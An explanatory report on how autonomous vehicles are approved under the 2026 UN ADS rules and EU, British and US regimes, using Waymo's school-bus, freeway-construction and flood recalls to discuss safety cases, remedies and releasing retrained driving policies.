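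These parts compensate for each other's weaknesses. Simulation covers many scenes but may be unrealistic, whereas a track test uses the real car but covers only a few scenes. Road tests include real traffic but seldom anything dangerous. Monitoring can reveal problems that all three missed, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

### Why the rules set few numerical limits

UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told the UN forum the new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not set a single performance threshold.

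A limit that suits a slow shuttle on a campus may be wrong for a lorry on a motorway. Nobody could verify a strict limit on deaths before deployment, because deaths are too rare. A fixed test is easier to check, but developers can train a policy until it passes without making it better at anything else. If the test always has a pedestrian crossing from the right at 5 km/h, a car that passes may still do badly when a child runs out from the left.

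The main objection to approval without thresholds is that the manufacturer largely chooses the standard it has to meet. It selects the scenes, builds the simulator and writes the argument, and it knows far more about the system than any assessor. Two authorities could also reach opposite conclusions from the same safety case. Countries that apply the UN Regulation have to accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be most lenient. When Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's expertise also apply to a country that accepts an approval, the UK replied that they apply only to the country that grants it.

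Numerical limits are easier to defend after deployment, when real driving can be counted. A regulator could require each manufacturer to predict rates for frequent events, such as wrongful passes of school buses per 10,000 encounters, and to publish the predictions before launch. If the cars then passed ten times as many buses as predicted, the regulator would have a reason to restrict them without waiting for a death. Different ODDs could have different limits. A company might predict a high rate to protect itself, but the public and the regulator could challenge the prediction before launch.

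The two texts differ in legal force. The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 treaty whose members grant approvals and recognise each other's. The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes countries without type-approval, such as the United States. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must consider it under its own procedures but does not have to adopt it. China said its national rules would build on the global text and add more detailed requirements.

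UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) confirms that the forum adopted the UN Regulation and established the global text. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. But the 1958 treaty normally gives its members six months to object to a new UN Regulation, which would put the start date around January 2027.

The guidance on interpreting the rules is not final either, and countries can adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

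### Who has to agree before the cars drive

| Place | Decision before service | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A national authority approves the type of vehicle | Rules in force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |
| Britain | The government authorises the vehicle, and driverless services need a licensed operator | Act passed in 2024, full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
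| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle itself, and some states require permits | Federal tests of driving behaviour at the planning stage |

An EU manufacturer submits its safety management system, safety concept and test results to a national authority, which audits them and runs its own tests. The approval is valid in every member state, but each state controls where and how the cars may operate. The EU opened this route in 2022 for small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 of each type per year. Its rules specify more numbers than the UN's, including the speed limits in its collision requirements for crossing pedestrians and, since the March 2026 amendment, for automated parking.

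Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and it is a crime to give false safety information or to withhold relevant information. This offence matters in a system built on safety cases, because an assessor has little chance of finding a test result that the company left out. Much of the detail is unsettled, including the safety principles that will guide the government's decisions.

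American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, without prior federal approval. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include almost nothing about how well software drives, so a robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals can meet them as any other car does. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can investigate afterwards and require a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. California and some other states also require permits.

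NHTSA is planning a rule with tests of "behavioral competencies", listed in the federal regulatory agenda as RIN 2127-AM99. A behavioral competency is a driving task a car must perform properly, such as yielding to a pedestrian or staying behind a stopped school bus. The tests would give the United States a minimum federal standard for driving, which it now lacks. They would be weak evidence of safety in situations they don't cover, so they would work better alongside a safety case than in place of one.

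### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

In most of the United States, drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them too early.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, explains the fault. The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. It had caused no known problems of this kind until Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

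| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the fault |
| Mid-September | The release is in broad use |
| 22 September | First known wrongful pass caused by the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee orders an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall |
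| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars |

The fix gives staying stopped for the school bus priority over moving out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The wrongful passes continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest on 12 January. In November, the district's lawyer had complained of five violations since a letter from Waymo dated 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but that cannot explain a violation in January.

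The January case had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

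The November fix may therefore have corrected the fault that Waymo described and still failed to keep the cars behind school buses. A recall remedy can be too narrow because the company defines the defect by its cause rather than by the behaviour the public cares about. In the worked safety case above, the second claim needs evidence about every reason the car might move off early, including a wrong answer from a person.

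When NHTSA opened its second inquiry, it said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA is now assessing whether the remedy was adequate and has not concluded that it failed. The public version of the filing omits the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The post also quotes Waymo as saying its cars have received no citations since March.

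If Waymo's statement is correct, it is good evidence that the cars improved. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, the cars would have received around 34 in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. Chance would not explain receiving none, although police and schools largely ceasing to issue citations could. Citations also miss some violations, including the first known wrongful pass. Later changes seem to have worked much better than the fix that Waymo recalled its cars for.

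### What the regulator tolerated

Waymo's low crash rate did not prevent two federal investigations of behaviour that had injured nobody. In a request for information, NHTSA said it was concerned that breaking school-bus laws may increase the risk of a crash or injury. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, NHTSA also asked whether the car had been appropriately cautious near a school while children were arriving.

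Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed, according to School Transportation News. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when the company announced the recall, it said its recent updates were sufficient and it would not suspend service near schools. NHTSA did not force it to, so in practice the regulator tolerated a fleet with a known fault as long as the company was working on it.

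Waymo could argue that its passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often and also pass school buses. Its Safety Board considered how often people pass school buses before deciding on the recall, although the filing gives no figures. The district was also asking for a shutdown of more than eight hours on every school day, including both rush hours.

But Waymo could have kept its cars off school bus routes while the buses were picking up children, instead of either keeping full service or closing for eight hours. The buses follow known routes at known times. Some passengers would have had longer trips, but that would have been worth it to remove most of the risk.

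### Construction cones on the freeway

Waymo limited its cars' freeway driving when they began entering construction zones, until it had better information about closures and a better way of responding to them. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 events. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway construction zones.

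On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the causes. The filing mentions no collisions.

The recall covered all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway driving. Waymo updated them between 16 and 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that has entered a construction zone.

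Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. The second group of events had shown within a month that the first response was too narrow, because knowing about a closed ramp does not help a car interpret cones in the next lane. It is not yet clear whether the June remedy has worked. A lack of reported incidents would be convincing only alongside the number of construction zones the cars had encountered, which the filing does not include.

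Floods led to a third recall, of about 3,800 cars, in May 2026. A month earlier, an empty Waymo had driven into a flooded lane in San Antonio, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA said Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. The tighter limits were not enough, and Waymo suspended service in Atlanta later in May because of flooding.

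In the freeway and flood cases, Waymo reduced its ODD before repairing the software. This is usually the safer order, since a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a freeway construction zone. It is easier when the hazard is limited to a particular kind of road or weather. School buses use ordinary streets, so avoiding them restricts service more, but it is possible because they run on timetables.

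### Releasing a retrained policy

The school-bus fault came from a change to a part of the prediction software that had no obvious connection with school buses. Retraining a driving policy makes such side effects more likely, because it can change the neural network's output in any situation, including ones nobody meant to change. An engineer who edits one hand-written rule, by contrast, can often tell which situations the edit will affect.

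Developers run regression tests, repeating earlier tests to check whether a new version of the policy has lost an ability. Suppose the old policy fails 50 of 10,000 simulated scenes and the new one fails 40, but 15 of those 40 are scenes that the old one handled. The developer has to examine those 15 separately, because minor improvements in parking would not make up for a new tendency to pull out in front of cyclists.

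Even a full set of old tests can miss a fault that depends on timing. If a simulated encounter ends five seconds after the car stops for a school bus, a policy that moves off after ten seconds would pass. Each failure in service should therefore become a set of new tests that vary the length of the stop, the position of the bus and the behaviour of nearby traffic. A test that repeats only the recorded case may miss the same fault in slightly different conditions.

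Some of the older evidence remains valid. If the new release changes only the driving policy, the developer need not repeat its brake tests. Pedestrian-detection results also still apply if that part of the software is the same. But evidence about what the car does after detecting a pedestrian applies only to the old policy, so the developer has to collect it again. Waymo combines tests of the new version with road data from earlier versions where it considers the behaviour still relevant. That judgement can be wrong, as the August 2025 release showed.

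A gradual rollout is the next safeguard, but it often misses rare faults. Suppose a fleet meets 100 stopped school buses each school day and the new policy wrongly passes one in 200. If 5% of the cars use the new policy for ten school days, they meet about 50 buses and have only a 22% chance of revealing the fault. Once every car has the policy, the fleet wrongly passes a bus every two school days on average. Developers can improve the odds of catching a fault early by sending the first updated cars, with safety drivers on board, to places where the changed behaviour matters most.

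The company may also need permission to release a retrained policy. Under type-approval, a manufacturer must tell the authority about changes that could affect what it approved. The authority can decide that the existing approval still covers the car, ask for more tests, or require an extension or a new approval. A retrained policy that drives the same streets may need only renewed evidence, while one that adds freeways or snow is more likely to need a further approval. In the United States, a company can generally release new software without asking NHTSA, which may then spend months examining whether the software worked.

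Prior approval delays repairs to dangerous faults. Waymo began sending out its school-bus fix six days after deciding to, and a two-month review would have left the faulty software in use for longer. Regulators could avoid most of this problem by treating restrictions and expansions of service differently. A company should be able to slow its cars, close roads to them or suspend service at once. It could then gather evidence that the repaired policy is ready to return to service.
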